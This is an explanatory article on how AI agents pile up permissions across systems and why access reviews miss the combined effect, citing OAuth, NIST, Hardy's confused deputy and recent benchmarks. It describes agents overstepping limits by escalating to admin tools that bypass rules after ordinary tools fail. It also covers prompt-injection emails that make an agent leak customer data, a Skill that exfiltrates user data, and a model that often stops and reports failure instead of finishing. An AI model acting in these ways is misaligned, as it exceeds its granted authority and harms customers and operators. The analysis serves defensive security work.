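# How AI agents accumulate access across systems, and why access reviews miss it

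## How an AI agent gets its access, and who is supposed to check it

An AI agent is a language model with tools, credentials and a goal. The model reads a request, picks a tool (such as a database query or a function that sends an e-mail), takes in the result and picks the next tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines agents in much this way and points out that they reach company systems through access controls that organisations set up for people and ordinary software. When an agent has access to several systems, its individually approved permissions can combine to allow actions that nobody approved. Companies try to catch excess access through access reviews, also called access certification, in which a responsible person confirms or withdraws each holder's access. These reviews were developed for employees, usually cover one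 system at a time, and often miss agents or the combined effect of their permissions.

Most of the terms defined here come from Parkinson and colleagues. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one customer table. A grant is a decision that gives an agent or a person one or more permissions. A credential is the key, token or certificate the holder uses to exercise those permissions. Effective authority is everything an agent can cause to happen at a given moment, directly or through the tools and credentials it can reach. If an agent can call a program that holds an administrator's key, the agent's effective authority includes whatever the program will do with that key on request, even if the agent never sees the key.

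### A support agent and its four connections

Suppose an online retailer sets up an agent to handle customer complaints. The agent has to identify the customer, check what they paid, read the returns policy and write back. That takes four connections, which the project team arranges with four different people over about two months.

| System | Who approves | What they approve | Credential that results | Where it sits |
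|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Database administrator | Reading the customer table | Username and password of an existing service account | The agent's configuration file |
| Billing system | Finance systems manager | Reading invoices; refunds up to $100 | An identifier and secret that belong to the agent, which it exchanges for short-lived tokens | The company's secrets vault |
| Document store | Head of customer support | Reading the support team's guides | A token in her name | The platform that runs the agent |
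| E-mail | IT administrator | Reading and sending mail from a new support address | An API key for the mailbox | A tool server that an outside vendor runs |

All four people act reasonably. The database administrator could create a new account for the agent, but the project team is in a hurry, so the administrator reuses the nightly reporting job's service account (an account for a program instead of a person). That account can read every table in the database. The head of support clicks "allow" on a consent screen, and the resulting token gives access to every document she can open, including the guides. Both credentials allow more than the approver had in mind.

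For the e-mail connection, the vendor's tool server holds the API key, a fixed string that identifies a piece of software to a service, rather than the agent. A tool server is a program that offers the agent a set of functions, such as "read mailbox" and "send message", and carries out the calls. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, treats the agent like any other client application. It sends a request, and the server that receives it has to establish who is asking and what they may do. A tool server adds a second check, because the agent identifies itself to the tool server, which then identifies itself to the mailbox. South notes that MCP's authorisation rules cover only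 the connection between agent and tool server, and that the onward connection often relies on custom code. An IT administrator therefore can't tell from the protocol how carefully the vendor handles the mailbox key.

### Tokens and scopes

The billing system and the document store both issue tokens under OAuth, an open standard for giving software limited access to an account. Before OAuth, an application that needed somebody's data usually asked for the person's password and kept it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The application got far more access than it needed, the person couldn't limit that access or set an end date, and the only way to cut off one application was to change the password, which cut off all of them. Under OAuth, the person logs in to an authorisation server and approves the request, and the server issues the application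 an access token, a string that stands for a particular lifetime and scope (what the token permits, such as "read invoices"). In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's stored photos without learning her password. An access token may last only a short while, but the server can also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. An agent can therefore keep its access even if a reviewer sees that its tokens expire every hour.

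### Whose authority the agent uses

The four connections differ in something that matters a good deal for review, namely whose name the agent acts under.

In the document store, the agent uses access delegated by the head of support, so it can't open anything she can't. But South observes that services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf as if the user had made it. If the agent opens four hundred files overnight, the log may well show that the head of support opened them. To remedy this, South recommends a token that names both the person who delegated the authority and the agent that used it.

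In the billing system and the mailbox, the agent has its own identity. OAuth provides for this too: Hardt describes a "client credentials" grant for an application that acts on its own behalf, or under an arrangement made in advance with the authorisation server. The logs now name the agent, but the permissions of the person making the request no longer limit what it does. A junior employee who may not issue refunds can ask the agent to issue one, and the agent's own permission is enough unless somebody has built in a check. This hazard is older than AI agents. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that software with higher privileges than its users may indirectly give those users more privileges than they were assigned.

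In the customer database, the agent uses the same service account as the nightly report, which is the hardest of the arrangements to govern. The database log records the reporting account whether a query came from the report or the agent. If the administrator changes the password to shut the agent out, the report breaks too. NIST lists shared accounts among the types an organisation may wish to prohibit, and tells organisations to weigh the lack of accountability before allowing them.

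Security practitioners use the term non-human identity for an account, key, token or agent identity that does not belong to a person. The reporting account, the billing identity and the mailbox key are all non-human identities. The document-store token is a borderline case, since software uses it but it carries a person's name. A single agent can use all of these. South also expects agents to alternate between independent work and work on a user's behalf, so whose access an agent is using may change from one call to the next.

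### The rules, and the review that enforces them

The principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule of access control, is that a user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. NIST applies it to users and to processes acting on their behalf, a category broad enough to include an AI agent. Under this rule, the support agent should be able to read only one table of the database and one folder of the document store.

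This is hard to do for an agent because the task keeps changing. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in repositories. If the user logs in with an older type of GitHub token that has the general "repo" scope, the agent gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, in every repository the user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work in a different repository. Whoever sets the permissions in advance has to choose between a grant that is too wide for most tasks and a more annoying one that keeps stopping the work.

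Separation of duties is a rule that the same party may not hold or use certain combinations of permissions. It is meant to stop one dishonest or careless person from carrying out a sensitive process alone. At the retailer, the employee who accepts a returned item may not also pay the refund. NIST notes that violations can span systems and applications, and tells organisations to consider all their systems together when they write the policy. The support agent, for example, reads the customer's claim in the mailbox and pays the refund in the billing system, and the two people who approved those permissions work in different departments.

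Access reviews exist to catch permissions that were appropriate when granted but have since become outdated. Under a control in the NIST catalogue, an organisation reviews the privileges of the roles or classes of users it selects, at an interval it chooses, and reassigns or removes any that are no longer needed. The catalogue doesn't specify who does the review. In companies, it is usually the line manager, and the review cycle has four steps.

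1. The identity team draws up a list of who has which access in a given system.
2. It sends each employee's entries to that employee's manager.
3. The manager marks every entry "keep" or "revoke", and an administrator removes what the manager revoked.
4. The team records the decision, the name and the date, so that an auditor can later see that the review took place.

An employee who moved from billing to marketing in March may still have refund rights in June. In an access review, her new manager sees the entry, knows that marketing doesn't pay refunds, and removes it. The review works because the manager knows what the employee's job involves. The personnel system also helps. NIST requires organisations to notify account managers when a user leaves or transfers, and to align account management with their termination and transfer procedures, so a well-run company might have removed her refund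 rights in March without a review.

The support agent has no line manager, and no personnel system would record a change in its job. Each of its four connections is listed in a different system, one under the name of a reporting job and another under the name of the head of support.

### Two names for what goes wrong

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) sorts 37 risks at the intersection of AI systems and digital identity management into eight domains. Two of the risks, both in the access governance domain, name the two halves of this problem.

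Cross-system privilege accumulation is the risk that an agent working with several systems gathers privileges as separately authorised grants combine. They describe the result as "aggregate access that was never explicitly approved" and rate the risk Critical, the highest of their three levels. The retailer's four approvers each agreed to something reasonable. Nobody approved the combination, but the retailer now has an agent that can read the whole customer database and also send e-mail to strangers.

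The certification gap for non-human identities is the risk that nobody reviews an agent's access, because review workflows depend on managers and employees to vouch for it. Kurtz and Krawiecka rate this risk High, the middle level. Their claim that such workflows "cannot be applied to AI agents" is probably too strong. The NIST control does not prevent a company from putting agents on the list, and the same catalogue includes service accounts among the accounts an organisation has to manage. But the retailer has nobody who can answer for the agent the way a manager answers for an employee. It is useful to extend the term to cases where somebody receives the agent's entries and ticks "keep" without knowing what they allow, since the review is then only a formality.

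Other writers see the same mismatch. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a "non-human identity problem" in which agents create identities with privileged access at scale, and argues that access management based on static policies and human logins cannot meet the agents' needs. But agreement among analysts is little evidence of how often the problem occurs or how much damage it does.

The severity ratings don't settle that either. Kurtz and Krawiecka arrive at them by combining an estimate of impact with an estimate of likelihood, and they draw on four kinds of evidence:

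- documented incidents
- recognition of the risk by regulators and standards bodies
- surveys and industry measurements of how widespread it is
- reports of state-backed attackers exploiting it

The paper describes its ratings as a structured expert assessment that nobody has yet validated against large-scale incident data. The rating for accumulation also has less support than some of the others. The paper's explanation of its method ties several Critical ratings to particular incidents or attack research, but accumulation is not among those examples. The paper later cites a vulnerability in a ServiceNow product as a case in which an attacker could have exploited accumulated privileges.

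A smaller reason for caution is that about half the risks in the paper's table are rated Critical and only four Medium, so the top rating does not set accumulation far apart from the other risks. Another is that the paper attributes one survey figure behind its likelihood estimates for this domain, that 45.6% of teams rely on shared API keys between agents, to two different sources. "Critical" and "High" are best read as two specialists' judgement, as of March 2026, about which problems deserve attention first. Because the ratings are not frequencies, a company could not use them to work out the odds that its own support agent will cause a loss.

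## How separately approved permissions add up to authority nobody approved

The permissions of the retailer's support agent can combine in several ways, only some of which are visible in a single list of all its permissions.

### Grants added over time

The most common way for an agent to gain authority nobody approved is also the slowest, a series of small approvals over several months. Suppose the project team connects the customer database in the first week, when the agent only drafts replies and an employee sends them. The database administrator lets the agent use the reporting account on that understanding. Seven weeks later, the IT administrator lets the agent send email itself because copying its drafts is tedious. In the spring, finance raises the refund limit from $100 to $250 to clear a backlog. Each approver considers one small addition to an agent that already seems to work. Nobody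 asks the database administrator whether the agent should still have the reporting account now that it can email strangers.

In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) calls this internal drift. Team membership changes, engineers update an agent's configuration without reviewing its access, and eventually the agent's access no longer matches what anyone intended. Tallam, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, stresses that drift can happen without an attacker.

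Suppose each of the four systems gives the agent five permissions, such as reading five tables in the database. The agent then has 20 permissions, which form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each system contains 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 of these pairs, for a total of 40. The other 150 pairs span two systems, and no single system's approver sees both permissions in any of them.

The number of cross-system pairs also grows faster than the number of connected systems. With *k* systems and *m* permissions in each, there are *m*²*k*(*k* − 1)/2 such pairs. If the retailer connects a fifth system with five more permissions, the new approver has to consider ten pairs within that system, but the approval also creates 100 pairs between the new permissions and those in the four older systems.

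Most of these pairs are harmless, and the agent needs many of them to do its job, such as reading the returns guide and paying refunds. So 150 is the number of combinations nobody has looked at, and a company that raised an alarm over each one would soon stop reading its alarms. But some pairs can do harm, such as reading the customer table and sending e-mail.

### Reading in one system and writing in another

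A fraudster emails the support address with an ordinary complaint, followed by a line telling the agent to look up another customer's home address and include it in the reply. This is called prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. If the attack works, the agent reads the message, queries the customer table and sends the answer. It has permission for all three operations. The database log records a normal read by the reporting account, and the mail log records a normal reply from the support team.

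Bhattarai and Vu, whose work Tallam cites, single out this combination of untrusted input, access to privileged data and the ability to act on the outside world. Because the combination takes three permissions, even a check of every pair could miss it. Twenty permissions form 1,140 groups of three, and only 40 of those groups lie within one system.

The retailer can't remove any of the three permissions, because the agent needs all of them to answer complaints. The leak is possible because nothing ensures that the record the agent reads belongs to the person it writes to. Even without an attacker, an agent that confuses two customers with similar names can cause the same leak.

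Two read permissions can also together reveal information that neither reveals alone. Suppose one database table holds survey answers with order dates but no names, and the billing system holds invoices with names and order dates. An agent that matches the dates can put names to the answers. Tallam calls this aggregation inference. It is an old problem in statistical databases and in the handling of classified information, and Tallam regards it as unsolved in the general case. Agents make it harder because they may find and read new sources during a task, so nobody can be sure beforehand which data they will bring together.

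### The confused deputy

An agent may also serve people who have fewer rights than it does, like the junior employee who asks for a refund. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account of this hazard, describes how a non-malicious compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

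1. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.
2. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, in a file in its own directory. To allow this, the staff gave it a licence to write any file in that directory.
3. The company's billing file was in the same directory.
4. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence for the directory and let it overwrite the file.

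The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use when it wrote a file. The confused deputy is partly a case of grants added over time. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. To discover this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

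The junior employee who obtains a refund through the support agent is in the same position as Hardy's user. The agent's situation is worse than the compiler's because it uses four credentials and takes requests from anyone who can write to it. Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler would use only that capability when it wrote the debugging output. Hardy's company sold a capability-based operating system, which is a reason for slight scepticism about his enthusiasm for the remedy, but his diagnosis of the problem holds regardless. Capabilities are harder to apply with a language model because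 instructions from the company, the employee and the customer's e-mail all reach it as text, and it may not reliably distinguish their sources. Software outside the model would have to keep each source's authority separate.

### Authority to let others in

Some permissions let their holder grant other permissions. Suppose the retailer's IT department runs a help-desk agent that approves requests to join staff groups. The agent can't open payroll files itself, but it can add an account to the payroll group, which gives that account access to all of them. In a list of permissions, "approve group membership" looks like a routine clerical task.

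In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) calls this gatekeeping and notes that conventional permission reviews may miss it, since the gatekeeper may have no sensitive access itself. If the help-desk agent can approve requests from its own account, the same party makes and approves the request, which Parisel classes as a separation-of-duties problem. An agent that can issue API keys has a similar power, because whoever receives a key can use it. Counting either agent's current permissions misses the access it can grant.

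### Influence on other agents

An agent without approval rights can still influence one that has them. Parisel gives the example of a fictional company where a requesting agent requests access to a release and writes supporting evidence into a review queue. A deciding agent reads the queue and writes its decision into another queue, which the requesting agent reads. The duties are formally separate because the requesting agent can't approve its own request, but the deciding agent relies on evidence the requesting agent supplies. An outsider who gains control of the requesting agent through prompt injection can slant that evidence or include instructions for the deciding agent.

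A shared file lets the agent that writes it influence the agent that reads it, but not the reverse. Parisel treats a direct messaging channel as letting each agent influence the other, even when one appears only to assign tasks, because the replies can also carry injected instructions. For example, the retailer's support agent might ask a courier company's agent where a parcel is and receive a reply containing an instruction to issue a refund.

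Parisel's estimate of how much this adds is deliberately pessimistic. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes every action of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain. Parisel states that such a chain doesn't prove that one agent can command another or that data has ever flowed along it. The measure is best read as an upper limit, because it will include many combinations that could never happen in practice. The later discussion of computing an agent's reach covers how to draw the map of influence that the measure needs.

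Agents' permissions are hard to keep separate when the agents share memory. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that hands subtasks to specialised agents with shared short-term memory. If one of these agents may read invoices and another may send mail, the mail agent can send out invoice details from the shared memory without ever having had access to the billing system.

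### What the agent keeps after access ends

Withdrawing a permission stops new reads, but the agent may still have what it has already read, in its context (the text the model is currently working from) or in a memory store it consults in later sessions. Suppose the finance manager removes the support agent's access to invoices on a Friday. On Monday an employee asks about a customer, and the agent says how much the customer owes, using a note it saved on Thursday. The billing system's records correctly show that the agent has no access, but its effective authority still includes disclosing what it saved from that invoice.

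Kurtz and Krawiecka list memory among the ways privileges accumulate across sessions, and claim that static access governance is "structurally unable to detect" this accumulation. That seems right for a review that covers only permissions, but a reviewer who also inspected the memory store might detect it.

Tallam distinguishes three moments when a system could check authorisation during a long task: when the task starts, at each retrieval, and before the result reaches the person who asked. A check at the start misses any permission withdrawn later. A check at each retrieval catches the withdrawal but doesn't affect material the agent has already fetched. A check before delivery can stop that material from going out if the system has recorded which sources went into the answer. Few people would think to ask a vendor when its system checks, but the timing determines whether revoking access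 at noon affects a report the agent began at eleven.

### Whether a right can ever leak

Researchers studied the general problem long before language models had access to databases. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether one can tell in advance that someone will never acquire a particular right.

Their model is a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), each column is an object (a file or another subject), and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table by checking whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carrying out a fixed list of simple operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A typical command lets the owner of a file give another user the right to read it.

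A starting table is unsafe for a right *r* if some sequence of commands enters *r* into a cell that didn't contain it before. By this definition, any table with an owner who can share a file would be unsafe, so Harrison and colleagues first remove the subjects that the owner trusts not to pass the right on. They then ask whether *r* can leak through anyone else.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the subject that stands for the next cell. Rights stand for the symbols on the tape and the machine's internal state, and each command carries out one step of the computation. A chosen right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether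 it will reach that state, so none can decide for every system whether the right will leak.

The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or finding an algorithm for a whole class of restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues give such an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they concede that such systems aren't very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the proof of how hard this restricted case is. An algorithm also exists if commands can't create new subjects or objects, but it probably needs exponential time in the worst case. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year whose security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

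For somebody governing an agent, the rules for changing access matter more than the access itself. An agent that has fixed permissions and can't grant any can't change the table. An agent that can start other agents, issue keys and approve requests has the powers that can create the hard case. The retailer can keep its question answerable by restricting those powers before it connects the agent, which is much easier than analysing the consequences afterwards.

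The model also covers access that lasts only a moment. One of its example commands lets a subject read a file indirectly by entering the read right and immediately deleting it, so the table looks the same before and after. Harrison and colleagues still count this as a leak, because a real program could copy the data before the right is deleted. The same problem arises today when an agent's access ends on Friday but its notes survive.

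### Joining systems that are each secure

In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* (1994), Gong and Qian studied a problem closer to the retailer's. They asked when connecting several systems, each with sound access rules, produces a combined system that is still secure.

Their example is a company merger. At a research organisation, Alice supervises Bob and may read his files, but he may not read hers. At the company that buys it, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and may read his files. After the merger, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. Somebody else then lets Bob use Diana's filing cabinet. Bob now has an indirect route to Alice's files, through Diana and then Charles, although his own organisation denies him access to them and nobody decided to give him that route.

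Gong and Qian propose two principles for judging such connections.

- **Autonomy:** any access that a system permits on its own must remain permitted after the systems are joined.
- **Security:** any access that a system denies on its own must remain denied after the systems are joined, whether the route is direct or indirect.

Together, these mean that if *u* and *v* belong to the same system, the connection doesn't change whether *u* can reach *v*. New access between different systems is acceptable unless somebody has explicitly forbidden it.

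An example from the paper shows why approving each link separately doesn't guarantee that the combined system is safe. In one system, *a*₁ can reach *a*₂ and *a*₂ can reach *a*₃. In another, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are arranged the same way. One administrator proposes letting *b*₃ reach *a*₂, and another proposes letting *a*₃ reach *b*₂. Either link is safe by itself. With both in place, *a*₃ can reach *b*₂, then *b*₃, then *a*₂, although the first system never let *a*₃ reach *a*₂. Each administrator could check their own link carefully and find nothing wrong, because the violation only appears when the two links are combined.

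Such violations are fairly easy to detect by comparing everything each member can reach before and after the connection. In the paper's model, the work grows at most with the cube of the number of members, which is manageable for a computer even in a big company. Finding the best repair, the one that keeps as many links as possible, is much harder. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If they are right, no fast method can guarantee a repair within a fixed number of links of the best one. The journal version, *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (1996), adds that the problem becomes undecidable in a general setting.

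Finding the best repair is hard, but a company doesn't usually need it. It can instead consider links one at a time and refuse any that would cause a violation when combined with those already in place. Gong and Qian note that this is quick and always leaves a secure system. However, an early link of little value may block two later ones that people need more. Most companies would accept this, although the method favours whichever department asks first.

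Security also depends on the shape of the network. If every system connects only to one central system, and each connection is secure, the whole network is secure. The same is true of a tree, in which systems branch out without forming a loop. If the connections do form a loop, the network can be insecure even when every part of it is secure.

### How well the theory fits agents

An agent with four connections looks like the centre of a star. If the theorem applied, the retailer would only need to check the agent against each system separately. Those checks would catch some problems. For example, checking the agent and the billing system together would find the junior employee's refund, which is access that the billing system denies.

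Gong and Qian's definition of secure interoperation wouldn't catch the stolen home address. In that case, someone who could only write to the mailbox gains access to the customer table, which belongs to a different system. The definition permits new access between systems by default, so the leak counts as secure unless the retailer has listed it as forbidden. In their main model, the list rules out only direct links. They leave a stricter version, which would also rule out indirect routes, as an extension. For agents the default should be the reverse, since the dangerous combinations mostly cross systems. The retailer needs its own rules about forbidden combinations, which no single system's policy can supply.

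The star is also fragile. A nightly copy of customer records into the document store links two of the outer systems, and so does a second agent that uses both billing and e-mail. Either link creates a ring of connections, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Other assumptions in Gong and Qian's model fit agents badly. They treat access as static, while an agent's connections change from month to month. They assume that if one member can read another's files, the second can't read the first's, which rules out two agents that answer each other's messages. Their model also has no memory, so removing a link removes the access, but an agent with saved notes can keep information after the link is gone.

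Harrison and colleagues remove trusted subjects before testing for leaks, but it is hard to decide whether an AI agent counts as trusted. The retailer trusts its support agent in that it chose the agent and wrote its instructions, but it can't rely on the agent to refuse a cleverly worded e-mail request. It is safer to leave the agent in the table and test what could leak through it, which is likely to reveal more possible leaks.

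The old theory suits agents better than it suited people in one respect. Both the merger example and the mathematics assume that if Bob can reach Diana and Diana can reach Charles, then Bob can reach Charles. Among people, that assumption is often too pessimistic, because Diana would have to leave Charles's papers in her cabinet or agree to fetch them. An agent that carries out requests, including some it finds in its mail, can take that step without anyone at the company agreeing to it.

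### Employees have access to many systems too

A sceptical manager might object that none of this is specific to AI. The head of customer support can read customer records, issue refunds and send e-mail to anyone. If 150 unexamined pairs are alarming in an agent, they should be alarming in her too, yet the retailer has never worried about them.

Much of this is right. The merger example involves only people, and the confused deputy was an ordinary compiler. Employees gather access as they change jobs, and they can misuse two permissions together just as an agent can. A colleague can talk them into breaking the rules as a favour, and a convincing fake e-mail can fool them. They also remember what they read after their access ends, and a company can't delete their memory as it can an agent's. The accumulation of access across systems is an old problem, and a company that handles it badly for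 its staff has no reason to expect to do better with agents.

The retailer, though, relies mostly on things other than access control to restrain the head of support. She works at a human pace, notices odd requests, knows who is asking, and could lose her job. These restraints explain why a company can tolerate broad permissions, and agents weaken several of them.

Speed is the easiest difference to put in numbers. Suppose an administrator withdraws a grant, but a token the billing system already issued remains valid for another hour. In that hour, an employee who opens one record a minute could open 60 more, while an agent that makes two calls a second could make 7,200. Tallam reports a similar result by Parakhin, in which the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An expiry time that was reasonable for a person may therefore be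 too long for an agent. Lazer and colleagues add that agents act continuously and with less human supervision, so a mistake that starts at night may continue until somebody arrives in the morning.

Prompt injection can let an outsider use the agent's permissions. The head of support can be tricked too, but the agent may be much easier to trick, because its whole job is to read messages from strangers and act on them, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings with almost no effort. Tallam describes prompt injection as not fully solved at the level of the model. Until it is, the retailer has to assume that the sender of an e-mail might be able to make the agent take any action it can take on the basis of that e-mail.

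Shared use may matter most for an access review. Only the head of support uses her access, and her manager can ask whether her job requires it. The support agent uses its access for every employee and customer who can send it a request, so a refund limit that is too high applies to all of them. An employee who wants a refund that he isn't allowed to issue may only have to ask the agent, whereas he would have to persuade the head of support, who knows his role and may well say no.

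How much these differences add to the risk is still a matter of reasoning, because measuring it would require comparing agents and employees with the same permissions. Even without that comparison, a company can let an experienced employee read the customer table and write to strangers, while allowing its agent only to look up the record of the customer whose complaint it is handling and reply to the address in that record.

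## What measurements, surveys and incidents show

The retailer's support agent is invented, so it can show how access accumulates but not how often this happens at real companies or how much harm it does. Evidence on frequency and harm comes from experiments and measurements, companies' answers to surveys, and incidents. A model's behaviour in a simulation, a manager's answer to a questionnaire and a theft of tokens can each produce an alarming number, but they support different conclusions.

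### What agents do with permissions they don't need

People leave most of their excess access unused, which Parkinson and colleagues say is why it persists. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents also leave it unused. The study used 544 simulated tasks and gave the agent six tools for each. Three were ordinary, and three had more power than the task needed, such as administrator rights or a way around the usual checks. In one task, the agent has to enrol a student in a biology course. It can use the registrar's normal process or force the entry with an administrator's tool that ignores the enrolment rules.

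Yang and colleagues had to make sure that every tool was sufficient by itself, because it is sensible for an agent to pick a powerful tool when the ordinary ones can't do the job. Two language models judged whether each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful tasks. The researchers also made the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error, though a second call would succeed. The powerful tools worked the first time. An agent broke the rule if, within five turns, it used a powerful tool while at least one ordinary tool was still untried.

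Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, at 64.9%, while three models stayed below 10%. Most violations followed a failure. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but it used one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration may therefore behave worse when a service goes down. Suppose the retailer's refund tool times out, and the support agent also has a direct connection to the billing database that somebody set up for testing. The agent may well write the refund there, where no refund limit applies.

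Yang and colleagues tested several remedies for early escalation to powerful tools. General safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, made little difference. In one model it cut a score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the rate of early escalation fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another, the escalation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This isn't very surprising, since correcting a timestamp is not a harmful request, even when the model uses an administrator's tool to do it. Instructing models to prefer the least powerful tool helped, though less once tools began to fail.

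Training aimed at the problem worked best. The researchers first showed the models worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. A model gained 1 point for finishing a task with ordinary tools alone and lost 1 point for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. But in both the training tasks and the test, an ordinary tool always worked on the second call. The model may partly have learnt that retrying works, which would help less in a real outage that lasts for hours.

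Because every agent had all six tools from the start, the experiment shows how agents use access but not how they come to have too much. It is good evidence that agents sometimes use permissions they don't need.

### A second run with different numbers

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks in October 2026 on eight models, seven of which had been in the first experiment.

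| Model | Used a powerful tool too early, Yang and colleagues | Used one too early, Parkinson and colleagues | Used one at any point, second run | Finished without one, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
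| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

The second run covered four of the six models that Yang and colleagues found above 30%, and only two of those four were above 30% again. Parkinson and colleagues call the comparison "indicative only", because the experiments differed in the order of the tools and the way the models ran. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. When the researchers added an irrelevant note about response time to every tool description, DeepSeek's rate of early use rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. These figures are more useful to a company as a rough ranking than as the probability that its own agent will misbehave.

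The definition of misuse has a surprisingly large effect on the results. Under the benchmark's main measure, an agent can use a powerful tool without penalty once it has tried each ordinary tool once. Kimi K2.5 used one too early in 18.0% of tasks, but used one at some point in 87.3%. Each of those later uses was avoidable, because a second call to an ordinary tool would have worked. But an agent has some excuse for trying a fourth tool when three have just failed. Which figure is better depends on whether the agent's owner would have wanted it to retry, escalate, or stop and ask.

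A low rate doesn't always mean an agent is useful, either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, stopped, and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. That is safe, but a manager who needs the work done may then give the agent broader access. Llama-3.1-8B looks restrained because it often called a tool that didn't exist after its first error.

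Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether telling the agent how powerful each tool is would reduce its use of powerful ones. They labelled every tool as read, write or administer and gave it a rating from 1 to 10. Early use of powerful tools fell on every model that had much room to improve. On four of them, however, an increase in later use offset most of the fall, because the agent tried the ordinary tools first and then escalated anyway. Combining the labels with a written instruction worked better. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks.

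### Excess access in real software

Simulations can't show how much access working agents hold. Measuring accumulation directly would require computing the combined access of many deployed agents and comparing it with what their owners meant to approve. The available measurements instead cover individual components, such as a tool server or a package of instructions, and several count something other than excess access.

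Nearly all automated software already had more access than it needed before companies had agents. Parkinson and colleagues, in their paper on elastic least privilege, cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code. It found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. They also cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. A finding that nearly all AI agents hold too much access would therefore not show that companies are more careless with agents than with earlier software. But excess access has different consequences when an agent holds it. A workflow runs the steps in its script, so its spare permissions mostly stay unused unless an attacker changes the script. An agent chooses its next step, and the tool experiments suggest that it will sometimes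 choose one that uses the spare permissions.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines Skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that teach an agent a task. Anyone can publish one. A Skill called "deep-work" is supposed to record working sessions and graph them, but it also tells the agent to send the report, the computer's network settings and a history of typed commands to an outside account on Telegram, a messaging service. Such a Skill uses the agent's existing access for something the user didn't ask for, and nobody grants the agent any new access when installing it.

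Wu and colleagues consider only sensitive actions, such as reading private data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. They count one as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it, or if the agent could complete the request without it. The same action can therefore be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. They collected 110,046 Skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and broken packages. Their software flagged 8,328 of these as suspicious, tested them against simulated requests, and confirmed 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312.

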